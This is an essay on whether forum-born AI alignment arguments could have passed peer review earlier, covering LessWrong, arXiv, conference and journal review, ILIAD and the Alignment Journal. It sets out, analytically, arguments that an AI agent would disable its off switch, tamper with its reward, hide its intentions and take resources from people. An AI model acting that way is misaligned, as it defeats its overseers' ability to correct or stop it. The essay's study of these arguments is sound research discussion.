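# Forum-born alignment arguments that later passed peer review, and whether venues could have reviewed them earlier

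## Forum publishing, peer review and the claim in dispute

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of its theory first appeared without peer review, on arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal publication, or on three websites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Its writers often said that academic venues could not review it. Machine-learning conferences and philosophy journals have since accepted some of this work, and people in the field disagree about what the acceptances show. The venues may have been able to judge the work all along, they may have changed since, or the writers may have revised the work to fit them.

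### Conceptual alignment work

The dispute concerns conceptual alignment work, which studies how AI systems could come to pursue unwanted goals or how people could prevent this. Such work relies mainly on argument, definitions or models rather than experiments.

A short example is the argument that an agent with almost any goal might resist shutdown. Take a program that runs a warehouse and always picks the course of action that it expects to fill the most orders. Suppose it expects to fill 1,000 more orders if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and it puts the chance of a shutdown at one in ten. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect to fill 900 orders. If it can disable the switch for the price of five orders, it can expect 995. So it disables the switch, although nobody gave it any wish to survive. In general, write V_on for what the agent expects to achieve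 while running, V_off for what it expects once it is off, p for the chance of a shutdown and c for the cost of preventing one. Resisting pays whenever p × (V_on − V_off) is greater than c. Orders play no special part in this, and proofs or cured patients would do as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider thesis instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. (A version of it later became a theorem.)

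A critic can challenge this argument without any data. The program may not plan far enough ahead for a shutdown next month to affect its choices. It may be able to achieve its goal in a minute, in which case V_on and V_off barely differ. It may treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that the person no longer wants the orders filled. And "almost any goal" means little until someone says how to count goals. These are objections to premises and definitions, so whether a given venue could have reviewed the argument depends on whether it had people who could raise them.

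The line between conceptual and applied alignment research is blurry. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), adamShimi described applied work as testing conceptual ideas by experiment or adapting existing fields such as reinforcement learning, and granted that some research falls in the middle. In the comments, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested drawing the line by subject, with conceptual researchers talking openly about superintelligence and applied researchers talking mainly about existing algorithms. adamShimi agreed that the two groups look like that but thought the difference in method mattered too. For peer review, it matters whether the method or the subject puts a reviewer off. Reviewers who have never assessed an argument without data have trouble with the method, while those who regard superintelligence as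 science fiction have trouble with the subject and could judge the same reasoning well if it were about something familiar.

### What the forums and arXiv check

Anyone can sign up to LessWrong. A staff member reads a new user's first post or comment before it goes live, according to the site team's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, and the team publishes what it rejects on a separate page. Established users' posts go live immediately, and readers vote them up or down.

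The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is more selective. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), about 50 to 100 members can post directly. Anyone else's submission enters a queue and gets a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. The post is already on LessWrong while it waits, so the administrators can consider the reaction there. The founders considered this an improvement on journals, and listed "distributed rating of quality (i.e. “peer review”)" among the advantages of a forum.

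The votes carry information, since many of the voters know the field. But no voter has to read to the end or check a step, and a post stays up even if its author ignores a serious objection. Closer scrutiny tends to happen in private. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier post by adamShimi, proposed a refereed journal for the field. David Manheim, who had published in specialised academic journals, commented that it was far-fetched to expect better review from a journal than from forum discussion and informal exchange. adamShimi answered that work on the Alignment Forum rarely drew feedback as deep as a peer review, or as the comments researchers leave on one another's unpublished Google documents. They disagree about the quality of review on the forum, but neither claims that the forum obliges anyone to review anything.

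*Volunteer Moderators* says that arXiv's moderators check each submission quickly, let acceptable papers through by doing nothing, and step in only over the subject category or the scholarly nature of the text. They don't assess whether the argument works. *Policies for specific content types* says that arXiv typically declines opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work. In a comment on David Krueger's *Publish or perish*, Manheim recalled working on two preprints that adapted forum material, one of them on Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it). Neither needed a referee's approval to appear on arXiv, but both needed heavy rewriting and expansion, and he thought the effort clearly worthwhile.

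arXiv has since tightened its rules for purely argumentative papers. On 31 October 2025 it announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. A position paper is a conference paper that argues for a view and need not report a new theorem or experiment. 404 Media reported that arXiv made the change because of a surge in papers that language models had made quick to write. The Decoder noted that position papers had never been an official content type and that moderators had accepted some at their discretion. Ordinary research papers can still be posted without peer review, but an alignment paper that the moderators class as a position paper must now pass peer review before it can appear on arXiv. Earlier authors could post such a paper without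 first submitting it to a journal or conference, and did not have to submit it later.

### How a machine-learning conference reviews a paper

The prestigious venues in machine learning are conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and they run on a fixed calendar. For ICML 2026, full papers were due by 28 January. Organisers first desk-reject papers that break the rules, which means refusing them without sending them to reviewers. Reviewers, most of whom have published in the field, state their expertise and, according to ICML, "bid" on the papers they would like to review. The organisers then assign papers, and an area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of submissions, checks the assignments. ICML tells its area chairs to make sure every paper has four qualified reviewers and receives at least three high-quality reviews, and to recruit emergency reviewers where necessary.

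Each reviewer writes a report and gives the paper a score. The authors read the reports and answer them in a rebuttal, after which reviewers may change their scores. The 2026 timetable from NeurIPS shows the pace:

- reviewers work from 29 May to 25 June, with an emergency period in July for missing reviews;
- authors see the reviews on 22 July and have until 27 July to reply;
- authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper until 3 August, and reviewers and area chair continue without the authors until 10 August;
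- the area chair writes a meta-review, and the authors learn the decision on 24 September.

That is just under four months from the start of reviewing, and authors get five days for the main rebuttal. ICML divides the exchange into a rebuttal, a reviewer's follow-up and an author's follow-up, and caps each at 5,000 characters. Within these limits, authors can correct a misreading or add a small experiment, but they can hardly rebuild an argument.

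The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. In its 2025 instructions, ICLR asked area chairs to attach a meta-review summarising the reviews and discussion, and they could add their own view of the paper's merits. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across area chairs and, at ICLR, help settle borderline papers.

Review scores influence acceptance decisions but don't determine them. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, an outside count, lists 19,814 submissions, of which the conference accepted about 27% and desk-rejected 4.6%. At least one accepted paper had an average score of 2.5, and at least one rejected paper had 7.0. The recorded scores may not reflect what reviewers thought at the end, because ICLR (2026) returned every score to its value before the rebuttal and froze the discussion after someone scraped and released the identities of authors and reviewers. But even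 in a normal year, a handful of people decide whether to accept a paper, and others might well decide differently.

For a conceptual paper, the step most likely to go wrong is matching it to reviewers. If nobody in the pool works on such arguments, the area chair has to choose reviewers who work on other topics, and the paper still gets its three or four reviews. An area chair can make up for some of this, and ICML says it wants area chairs with knowledge broad enough to judge a submission's contribution relative to prior work. But they still have to know the prior work, and for a forum argument most of it may be on the forum.

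### How a philosophy journal reviews a paper

Philosophy journals have no common deadline. An author sends the paper to one journal at a time, usually with their name removed, and an editor reads it. Editors at selective journals desk-reject a large share of submissions, often with little or no explanation. If the editor thinks the paper has a chance, they invite specialists to referee it and may have to ask several before one or two agree.

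The referees write reports, normally without numerical scores, and recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. Journals rarely accept a paper outright in the first round. The best an author can usually hope for is an invitation to revise and resubmit. The author then rewrites the paper and explains in a letter how the new version meets each criticism, and the editor commonly sends both back to the same referees. This can happen more than once. The process may take a few months or well over a year, and an author whose paper is rejected at the end has to start again at another journal. Some papers go through a special issue, a journal issue on one theme, usually run by invited guest editors who may know the topic far better than the journal's regular staff.

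So philosophy and machine-learning venues have nearly opposite weaknesses. Philosophy referees routinely judge arguments without experiments, so the form of the shutdown argument would not seem odd to them. But they may be unable to say whether its picture of a goal-directed agent fits any system that engineers are likely to build. Machine-learning reviewers are better placed to judge that, but they have less practice judging arguments without experiments. The claim that academic venues could not review this work could therefore be true of one group and false of the other.

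### Unable, unwilling, or not worth the effort

People who explain why forum work stayed on forums tend to conflate three claims. The first, the capacity claim, is that existing venues lacked the reviewers or criteria to judge conceptual alignment work. The second is that venues were unwilling to consider it, whether or not their reviewers could have judged it. The third, which is weaker than the first, is that venues could judge the work, but too slowly or with too little useful feedback to make submitting worthwhile.

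MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) mix these claims in *An alignment journal*, which announced a refereed journal for foundational alignment research. They attribute gaps in existing review partly to a lack of suitable reviewers for some kinds of work, which is the capacity claim. They also want to serve papers that do not suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because they do not improve on a benchmark, which has more to do with what reviewers will reward. Their complaint that existing institutions move too slowly is a third claim, about delay. All three claims can be true, but they need different evidence.

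A good referee report is the best evidence against the capacity claim. If ordinary reviewers, chosen in the usual way, found the weak premise in an argument like the one about the off switch, or asked for the definition it needed, then the venue could review it. A rejection for sound reasons refutes the capacity claim as well as an acceptance does, and arguably better than an acceptance based on three vague reviews. Competent reports from 2024 are good evidence about 2024 but weaker evidence about 2016, when fewer reviewers had encountered the ideas.

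We can test the claim that venues were unwilling to review this work by looking at how editors handled the papers they received. Desk rejections for scope support the claim, as do reviews that dismiss the subject without addressing the reasoning. Each case in which an editor sends such a paper to referees and decides on the merits weakens it. Review for a special issue is weaker evidence against the claim than review for an ordinary issue, because the guest editors have already announced that they want the topic. If nobody submitted a paper, we can learn something about what its author expected but nothing about the venue.

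A paper's acceptance doesn't refute the cost claim, since the author may have spent a year getting it accepted and learned nothing. Testing the claim means comparing the hours and the delay with what review brought: errors found, arguments improved, and readers who would never have opened a forum post. Krueger's post describes some conversations in which alignment researchers told him that writing for conferences was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Someone who reasons like that may have no opinion on whether reviewers are competent. If the capacity claim is true, the cost claim more or less follows, because incompetent review is worth little effort, but the cost claim could be true even if reviewers are competent.

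Some posts may not have been ready for any reviewer. In *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the same journal's team invites several kinds of work, including "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong", but says it will decline without review agenda and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. The team founded the journal because they thought other venues served the field badly, yet they would still turn some forum writing away. A venue's refusal of a vague post is therefore poor evidence that the venue lacked capacity.

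### Three routes into print

The word "accepted" also covers papers with quite different histories. A forum-born argument is one that somebody developed and published on a forum before rewriting it for a refereed venue. A cross-posted draft is a paper written for an academic venue from the start and also posted on a forum or arXiv. Sometimes an academic writes a separate paper defending or criticizing an argument that circulated on the forums.

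Cross-posted drafts are weak evidence about the capacity claim. Their authors chose the question, the method and the literature with referees in mind, so acceptance shows only that a venue could review a paper written for it. An academic's own paper is better evidence, at least about subject matter. If a philosophy journal publishes a critique of instrumental convergence, its editors were willing to consider the topic and presumably found someone to referee it. But the critic has already restated the forum's argument in the profession's terms and tied it to work that referees know, and may have kept only the part that fits.

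Forum-born arguments are the most direct test of the capacity claim, because reviewers are given the same arguments that were supposedly beyond review. The original forum post also provides a dated record of the argument before any referee commented on it. Readers can compare the post with the published paper to see what the authors changed and, where a conference has made its reviews public, check what the reviewers asked for.

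Rewriting a forum post for submission weakens the test because it can change what reviewers judge. If the authors added citations, tightened the definitions and cut the jargon, reviewers still judged the original argument, but if they added a theorem or experiments, reviewers may have judged mainly the addition, which machine-learning conferences have always been able to review. Authors also choose which posts to convert and will naturally start with the easiest, so even a run of acceptances could leave the hardest cases untested.

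## The case that venues could not review the work, or were not worth the cost

### Competent reviewers who miss the question

In 2021 adamShimi argued in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* that it is hard to persuade academic venues to accept some alignment research. One example was *Logical Induction*, a mathematical paper on how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Another was *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argues that training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

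adamShimi did not accuse conference reviewers of incompetence. An author who got a paper into NeurIPS would probably receive useful reviews, but adamShimi expected them to deal with its short-term relevance to machine learning and to pass over the alignment question behind it. The post asked readers for feedback on this point, so it was an expectation and not a report of what reviewers had done.

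Referees could plausibly have struggled to judge this work. A referee with the right mathematics can check every theorem in *Logical Induction*, but to judge whether the theorems help anyone build a safe AI system, the referee has to know why alignment researchers wanted such a theory. With *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a referee might ask which trained network has ever behaved as the paper describes. That is a fair question for an experimental paper, but this one was mostly about systems that nobody had built when it appeared in 2019. A referee who insisted on an answer could have rejected it without finding a flaw in the argument.

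The proposed journal would have dealt with this by requiring authors to explain why their work was useful for aligning AI systems and, ideally, by including at least one referee from a different part of the field. It would have published the reviews next to the papers and named the referees, since adamShimi thought people in such a small field could guess who had written what anyway. But adamShimi did not plan to run the journal, and nobody else took it on.

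In April 2026, Jess Riedel, Dan MacKinlay and three co-authors set out plans for an actual journal in a second post titled *An alignment journal*. They made more specific complaints, writing that traditional journals often lack knowledge of the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it. They also wrote that machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, rely on a restricted pool of rushed and weakly motivated reviewers, and often have no place for research outside conventional computer science.

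The complaint about journals is that they lack the capacity to review the work, while the complaints about conferences are more about what reviewers reward and how much time they have.

A commenter on adamShimi's proposal gave a reason why the shortage of reviewers could be permanent. People worried about catastrophic risk from AI often choose a subject because it seems important and is understudied in academia, where work on it earns too little credit. Once academics take the subject up, these researchers and their funders tend to move to another neglected one. If so, academic reviewers will always be unprepared for some alignment work, even after they learn to judge the older topics. The commenter concluded that an academic-style journal couldn't fix this and that people should put their effort elsewhere.

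Some researchers keep working on the same idea for years instead of moving on, which weakens this version of the capacity claim. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice, in 2009, and alignment researchers were still proving theorems about it in 2025.

### An estimate of two papers a year

A commenter whom the others call Ryan thought a journal would be a mistake for the time being. He agreed with adamShimi that it was very hard to publish papers like *Logical Induction* and *AI Safety via Debate*, which proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He also saw some pressure to write more conventional research, but he considered this an acceptable trade-off for working in a prestigious field, and he thought the problem was shrinking fast.

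Several conferences had added AI safety keywords, and an author who used one could expect reviewers who were on average neutral or even vaguely sympathetic. About ten safety papers had appeared in well-regarded venues over the previous year. Their authors would review under the same keywords the next year, so the next batch of papers would more easily find competent reviewers.

Ryan also worried about prestige. He thought journals and conferences exist mainly to certify that work is good, and a new journal certifies very little if nobody respects it. Another commenter had seen this happen with a journal on artificial general intelligence that had published some safety work. Safety researchers had said a paper in it was probably not worth reading.

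When adamShimi asked what would have to change, Ryan listed conditions that should mostly hold before anyone started a journal:

- the field publishes three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference did at the time;
- about six well-placed professors want to be editors;
- there is more than a 20% chance that another group will start a similar but worse journal within three years;
- more than 20 great papers a year can't get into the top AI journals.

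He put the last number at about two.

If that guess was roughly right, it was a good argument against starting a journal, since a journal can't run on two papers a year. It is weaker evidence against the capacity claim. Suppose alignment researchers wrote twelve strong papers in a year and placed ten of them. Venues could have that success rate even if all ten papers contained experiments or familiar kinds of theorem, and the other two were the year's only strong conceptual papers. Ryan didn't break his figures down this way, though his examples of papers that were hard to publish suggest that the failures were concentrated in unusual work.

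The estimate also leaves out papers that nobody wrote. A researcher who expects a rejection may publish the argument only as a forum post, and one who gives in to the pressure Ryan described writes a different paper. Ryan was talking about AI venues, so his guess doesn't cover philosophy journals either. Still, if he was roughly right, AI venues were not turning away many finished, excellent papers.

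He expected the balance to shift in one and a half to three years. Access to conferences did improve, though it's hard to say by how much. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a special track on alignment in its 2026 conference. The call for papers, quoted in *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, invited work on supervising increasingly capable systems and on controlling systems that may surpass human intelligence. So by 2025 an author could submit a paper on superintelligence to a large AI conference without disguising the subject. The list of topics doesn't show whether the track had reviewers who could judge such a paper if it contained no experiments.

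### Months of waiting for thin feedback

Even a researcher who trusts the reviewers may decide not to submit. Alignment researchers have complained on the forums that a four-month wait is considered good, that few reviewers know the field, so their reports dwell on distractions, and that many reviewers put in little effort. AAAI's alignment track was slightly faster. Full papers were due on 1 August 2025, the first rejections went out on 12 September, and everyone else waited until 8 November, 99 days after the deadline. But a rejected author has to wait for the next conference deadline, and getting a paper accepted on the third attempt can easily take a year.

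Writing the paper also takes time. Doctoral students in machine learning spend much of their first year or two learning to write papers that conferences accept, and many people who write on the forums never had that training. An independent researcher may have nobody to teach them.

One commenter on adamShimi's proposal, who had published a few peer-reviewed physics papers, said they had received only one useful remark from reviewers, about a typo in an equation, and that the rest was gatekeeping. The commenter later came to think that peer review could be good if done well, partly because a request to review a particular piece would motivate them to work harder on it than they would on a public post.

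Another commenter thought people were asking the wrong thing of referees, because peer review is mainly quality control. In this view, the comments that move a field forward are more like suggestions to combine one person's idea with another's, which come up more often in private documents and comment sections than in formal reviews.

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference for mathematical alignment research, set out the advantages of an ideal forum in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), although they were starting a refereed venue. On such a forum, a post reaches its readers almost at once and with almost no effort. Feedback takes hours or days, and the author can keep correcting the text. The people who respond are those most interested in the work, whereas an editor has to guess who they might be.

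This last advantage matters most for conceptual work. If only a dozen people understand a topic well, a conference may have none of them among its reviewers, but on a forum only one of them needs to see the post and explain to the others why it is worth their time. Forum discussions may work as well as they do partly because no grants depend on them. If funders started using them to decide whom to support, people would have reasons to flatter their friends and attack their competitors.

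The right person often doesn't see the post, or sees it and says nothing. The commenter who valued comment sections so highly also admitted to going months without reading the Alignment Forum because it was too distracting, and then having little motivation to comment on a two-month-old post. The Alignment Journal team similarly complains that a few papers published online attract deep scrutiny, while the rest often get no deep expert review. Authors with good connections can send colleagues a private draft, but newcomers have no such colleagues, and later readers can't see the comments on that draft.

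adamShimi's own evidence also favours some kind of organised review. In the discussion of the journal proposal, the most useful feedback that adamShimi could recall seeing on the forum lately was a review of a paper by Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, and it came from a review process that LessWrong had organised. Ordinary commenting hadn't produced it. adamShimi went on to suggest a token system for the Alignment Forum, in which a member would earn the right to request a review by writing one for somebody else.

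David Manheim favoured the existing conferences over a separate journal for safety research. He doubted that a journal would give better feedback than informal discussion. Journal articles are often a year or more out of date when they appear, while computer scientists post a paper on arXiv and then present it at a conference, which lets others build on it sooner. Manheim thought that safety researchers would lose by giving this up, and that their own journal could isolate them further from mainstream AI research. People who agree that refereeing is slow can still disagree about whether to submit, depending on how much they think they gain from readers outside the field.

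### Nine papers in eight months

The first ILIAD conference gave alignment researchers a chance to improve on the venues they had criticised. About 120 people attended the conference, which was held in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers believed that academic journals and conferences were a poor fit for conceptual, mathematically abstract and long-term alignment research, and they decided to referee and publish some of the attendees' work.

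*Proceedings of ILIAD* lists the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Academics accuse alignment researchers of sloppiness, of reinventing existing results and of ignoring the strongest criticism, while alignment researchers find academics slow, preoccupied with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. ILIAD's organisers saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms. If the charge of sloppiness is right, some of the rejections that alignment researchers blamed on ignorant reviewers may have been deserved.

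The first issue contained nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. The organisers called the delay "silly" and said two months should be the maximum. They had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and since the proceedings weren't anyone's main priority, the workload became a burden. But they received enough submissions, which had been their biggest uncertainty, and thought the overall quality was good.

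So a venue run and refereed by alignment researchers took more than twice as long as AAAI's alignment track and produced the same kind of mismatch that adamShimi and others expected at conferences. Hostility to the subject can't explain either problem. Careful refereeing takes time that busy people would rather spend on their own research, and they put it off whatever the paper is about. This supports the claim that review wasn't worth the effort, but it applies to refereeing in general and gives no reason to think that the established venues were especially bad at it.

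The mismatch was partly the organisers' own doing, since they had not let reviewers bid on papers as ICML does. Random assignment causes problems because not every alignment researcher can review every alignment paper. In the 2021 discussion, adamShimi doubted that anyone could write a textbook on alignment, because the fundamentals differ so much between research directions. Someone who works on how an AI system can learn human preferences may have little to say about a paper on how an agent should reason about a world it is part of. When people say that conferences have no alignment reviewers, they may need a few particular people, whom an alignment venue would also have to find and persuade.

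The first issue had only nine papers and its organisers were inexperienced, which limits what we can conclude from it. They changed a good deal for the second issue, which was tied to the 2025 conference ODYSSEY. Referees would receive about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One referee per paper would get another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", which describes the paper and its flaws for potential readers. The total came to about $850 a paper. The Alignment Journal team later reported that the first reports arrived promptly but that referees were slow to respond in the discussion after the conference. The team couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline, and it had not yet paid the referees or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

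The organisers' rule for choosing what to review amounts to a narrower claim about venues' capacity to review. They asked whether a topic was worth studying and whether any other venue could review it substantially better. They would therefore generally turn away research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, because good journals already accept it. They were prepared to accept an imperfect review for work that nobody else would review, and the referees could use the reviewer abstract to tell readers how unsure they were.

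### What a reviewer abstract can reveal

Outsiders can learn little from an acceptance alone about whether the referees understood the paper. A reviewer abstract gives them something to check. The Alignment Journal team reprints one from the ODYSSEY proceedings, and it concerns the kind of work that venues supposedly couldn't judge.

The paper, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is about updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent that follows this theory does what it would have committed to before it observed anything. Demski asked when such an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow another theory. Any theory will look bad in a world that punishes agents simply for holding it, so he first needed to define a fair decision problem, in which an agent is rewarded or punished only for its decisions.

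Daniel Herrmann, the referee who wrote the abstract, explained the two main results. The first is that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. The second gives conditions under which that trust is justified. Herrmann warned that both theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He also found that Demski's framework treats two agents who make different observations the same way as one agent who could make either observation but makes only one. This is acceptable for an updateless theory but suits rival theories less well, so the framework is of limited use in deciding between them.

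This is a good referee report because it identifies the assumption that matters and explains what goes wrong if a reader rejects it. It shows that somebody could referee forum-born decision theory in 2025, which counts against the idea that such work is beyond review. But the capacity claim is about existing venues, and the organisers of an alignment conference found a suitable referee more easily than the editor of a general journal would have.

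### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which Riedel and MacKinlay now manage, grew partly out of this experience and tries to solve both problems by paying referees. Its team's starting proposal would pay $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline. Writing the reviewer abstract would earn another $300. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500, including the abstract.

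The team considers an average refereeing cost of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, because a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. Refereeing would add between 1.5% and 6% to that cost. But some government employees and foreign students may not accept payment, and the team worries that outsiders will see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

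To find suitable referees, the editors announce each paper that passes their initial screening and let any researcher volunteer to review it. They then choose among the volunteers and people they approached themselves. This keeps the main advantage of a forum, which is that interested readers find the paper, while an editor still checks that the reviewers know the subject. It also lets outsiders work out which papers the journal considered but never published.

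The Alignment Journal has three main criteria for acceptance. A paper's claims must be correct, and any arguments it relies on must be sound. It must improve our understanding of intelligent systems in some principled way. And it should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Strict novelty isn't required, so a good synthesis can qualify. A paper's main claim should still matter if the reader ignores the specific models, datasets and benchmarks in it.

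Much of what the editors decline without review is ordinary machine-learning research:

- benchmark and dataset papers;
- tests of what models can or tend to do, if they come with no theoretical or conceptual advance;
- training techniques that the authors judge mainly by performance;
- reports of what someone found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

A conference reviewer who wants better benchmark scores would prefer almost the opposite. The editors reject weak position essays and surveys without deep synthesis.

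Authors must post a preprint before they submit, but the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate preprint server doesn't permit. This should help anyone whose position paper arXiv won't accept.

The founders had more trouble deciding whether to include philosophy. After the journal's first announcement, a reader asked whether it would take very abstract and speculative philosophy, including work whose author hadn't yet reached a clear view. Riedel replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in it. He also thought it risky for a new technical journal to publish in areas with less objective standards, and wrote that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning." He thought separate sections for mathematics, experiments and philosophy might help but would be hard to get right. But he saw no point in a journal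 that left out the work that matters, and he invited someone to compile a list of philosophy papers it ought to be able to publish.

Riedel's first reason concerns his own journal's capacity. His second concerns reputation, and an established venue could have given the same reason for turning away alignment papers ten years earlier. People who had set out to serve neglected conceptual work were therefore hesitating over its most speculative part, for much the same reasons as the venues they were criticising. The reader who asked the question had conceded that such work would be especially hard for reviewers to judge.

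The founders have since moved some way towards philosophy, and the Alignment Journal now welcomes work that connects alignment with moral philosophy, including metaethics, or with decision theory. Its eight-member senior editorial board includes the philosopher Seth Lazar and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, so Ryan's earlier condition about well-placed editors is at least much closer to being met. For now, the editors are still unlikely to review work on the ethics and governance of AI.

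Riedel had hoped to receive the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. The editors began by inviting selected authors, and on 22 October 2026 they announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and no published ones. Two of the four had no referees yet, one had one of the two it needed, and one had two of the three it needed.

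Three of these papers prove mathematical results, and the fourth is a critical review of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, one of the mathematical papers, takes up an old LessWrong argument that a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong idea of what people value could cause a catastrophe. It models an agent that has passed an idealised form of alignment training, and works out when that agent would still cause a catastrophe. It was one of the two papers still waiting for a first referee.

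## The case that venues could have reviewed it all along

Michael Cohen thought the usual reasons for not submitting work for peer review were excuses. On 9 March 2023 he published a long post on the EA Forum about how effective altruists decide what to believe, and part of it defended peer review. He was doing a doctorate on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, and admired much of the writing that had drawn people to the subject.

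### One acceptance against the excuses

The reasons Cohen listed for avoiding journals and conferences were mostly familiar complaints about effort, delay and reviewers who didn't understand the work, plus the charge that peer review was only a contest for status.

He answered the capacity claim, the complaint about reviewers, from his own experience. A venue with AAAI's name had peer-reviewed and accepted his entire account of how AI could threaten human survival, including the claim that extinction is likely under certain conditions. He suspected this would astonish people who worried about AI and disliked peer review. If reviewers could follow an argument for human extinction, then "they won't understand" doesn't work as a general excuse.

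Cohen granted that peer review is slow and laborious. But he thought that checking claims and reaching agreement about them takes somebody's time under any system, just as somebody has to pay for developing a drug, so the burden on authors doesn't show that the system is inefficient. As for status, he pointed out that people also give it to refereed work, which would make little sense if referees were bad at telling strong papers from weak ones.

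He therefore advised funders and policymakers to ignore the excuses and rely on refereed work. He said people who can't check unrefereed conclusions should ask for better evidence than membership of the same movement, though he didn't say the conclusions were false. He advised researchers to look through the work of people who refuse to submit and turn the good points into papers. He also thought that anyone who has tried and failed to get a claim past referees should be very reluctant to build a worldview on it.

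One objection is that such a rule would have prevented the field from starting, since nobody had peer reviewed its first arguments. Cohen replied that finding a claim worth investigating is different from accepting it. Suppose a president had found LessWrong before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and had declined to base policy on such immature research. Cohen thought this would have been an unfortunate mistake, but the president would have been following a good rule, and researchers could have kept investigating. He complained that AI safety researchers often confuse the two. A post offers an intuition for a claim, and readers say the claim is worth investigating. After enough people have said so, it starts to sound plausible, and others begin work that assumes it is true.

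Cohen's main argument for peer review was that many communities have wanted a good way of finding the truth together, nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it. He thought outsiders should defer to that choice even if nobody could explain it, and he offered his other arguments as possible explanations. He also counted it as peer review when everyone with the technical knowledge to follow a piece of work agrees that it is correct, as physicists came to do with general relativity. He didn't count forum comments and votes, partly because commenters can't stop publication and authors therefore take their comments less seriously.

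### What the accepted paper argues

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published the argument in *AI Magazine*, an AAAI periodical, as *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which software chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. Their agent plans far ahead in a world it knows only partly and has to learn from experience what earns the reward.

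That experience is ambiguous. Suppose the owners of a warehouse send a program a number every evening as a reward for the orders it has filled. Every reward so far fits equally well with the hypothesis that filling orders matters and the hypothesis that the number arriving in the program's memory matters. As long as the owners send accurate numbers, the program can't tell the two hypotheses apart by watching.

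The agent can tell rival models of its reward apart by changing the number without filling any orders. Cohen called this the key point in a comment on the EA Forum. Sufficiently advanced agents probably have to test rival models of what leads to reward, or they would fail at some tasks. So an agent may try tampering even if it considers the intended goal much more plausible, as long as the test gives up little reward and the agent has a long future to use the result.

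Some invented figures show why. Suppose the program gives the memory hypothesis a probability of 1%, running a test means giving up one day's reward, and successful tampering would double the program's reward for the next 10,000 days. The expected gain is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 days' reward, in exchange for one. More generally, testing is worthwhile whenever q × T × g is greater than c, where q is the probability of the memory hypothesis, T is the number of days remaining, g is the extra reward per day and c is the reward given up to run the test. Cohen made an exception for cases like chess, where he expected the intended goal to be so much simpler than the alternative that q would be too small to justify a test.

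If the test succeeds, instrumental convergence applies, and the program gains by keeping people from correcting the number or switching it off. More resources make interruption less likely, and no amount is obviously enough. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. This step also assumes that the agent has a wide enough range of actions for some plan of this kind to exist, and that it can beat people in a contest that can be won. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, compares our chances in that contest to those of a Go player against the program AlphaGo.

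A later restatement, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), adds that an agent would risk a shutdown if it tampered early, so it would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. The prospect of tampering later would therefore give it a reason to deceive people and preserve itself now.

Critics can dispute the argument's starting premise, that the agent seeks reward. The interviewer in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea about the paper, discussed whether such systems really aim at reward. Rewards during training strengthen some behaviour and weaken the rest. The resulting system might have a set of habits, or a goal unconnected with reward, and never form a hypothesis about what its reward consists of. Cohen's agent is unsure whether its past rewards were simply the signals in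 its memory, but it does seek reward of some kind. A reader who rejects that premise can accept every later step and still not expect the catastrophe.

Most of the paper's other weak points are also premises that a reader has to judge by reasoning. Its subject and method therefore resemble those of the conceptual work that venues supposedly couldn't review, although we can't tell from a single acceptance how well the referees judged the paper.

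### An argument older than LessWrong

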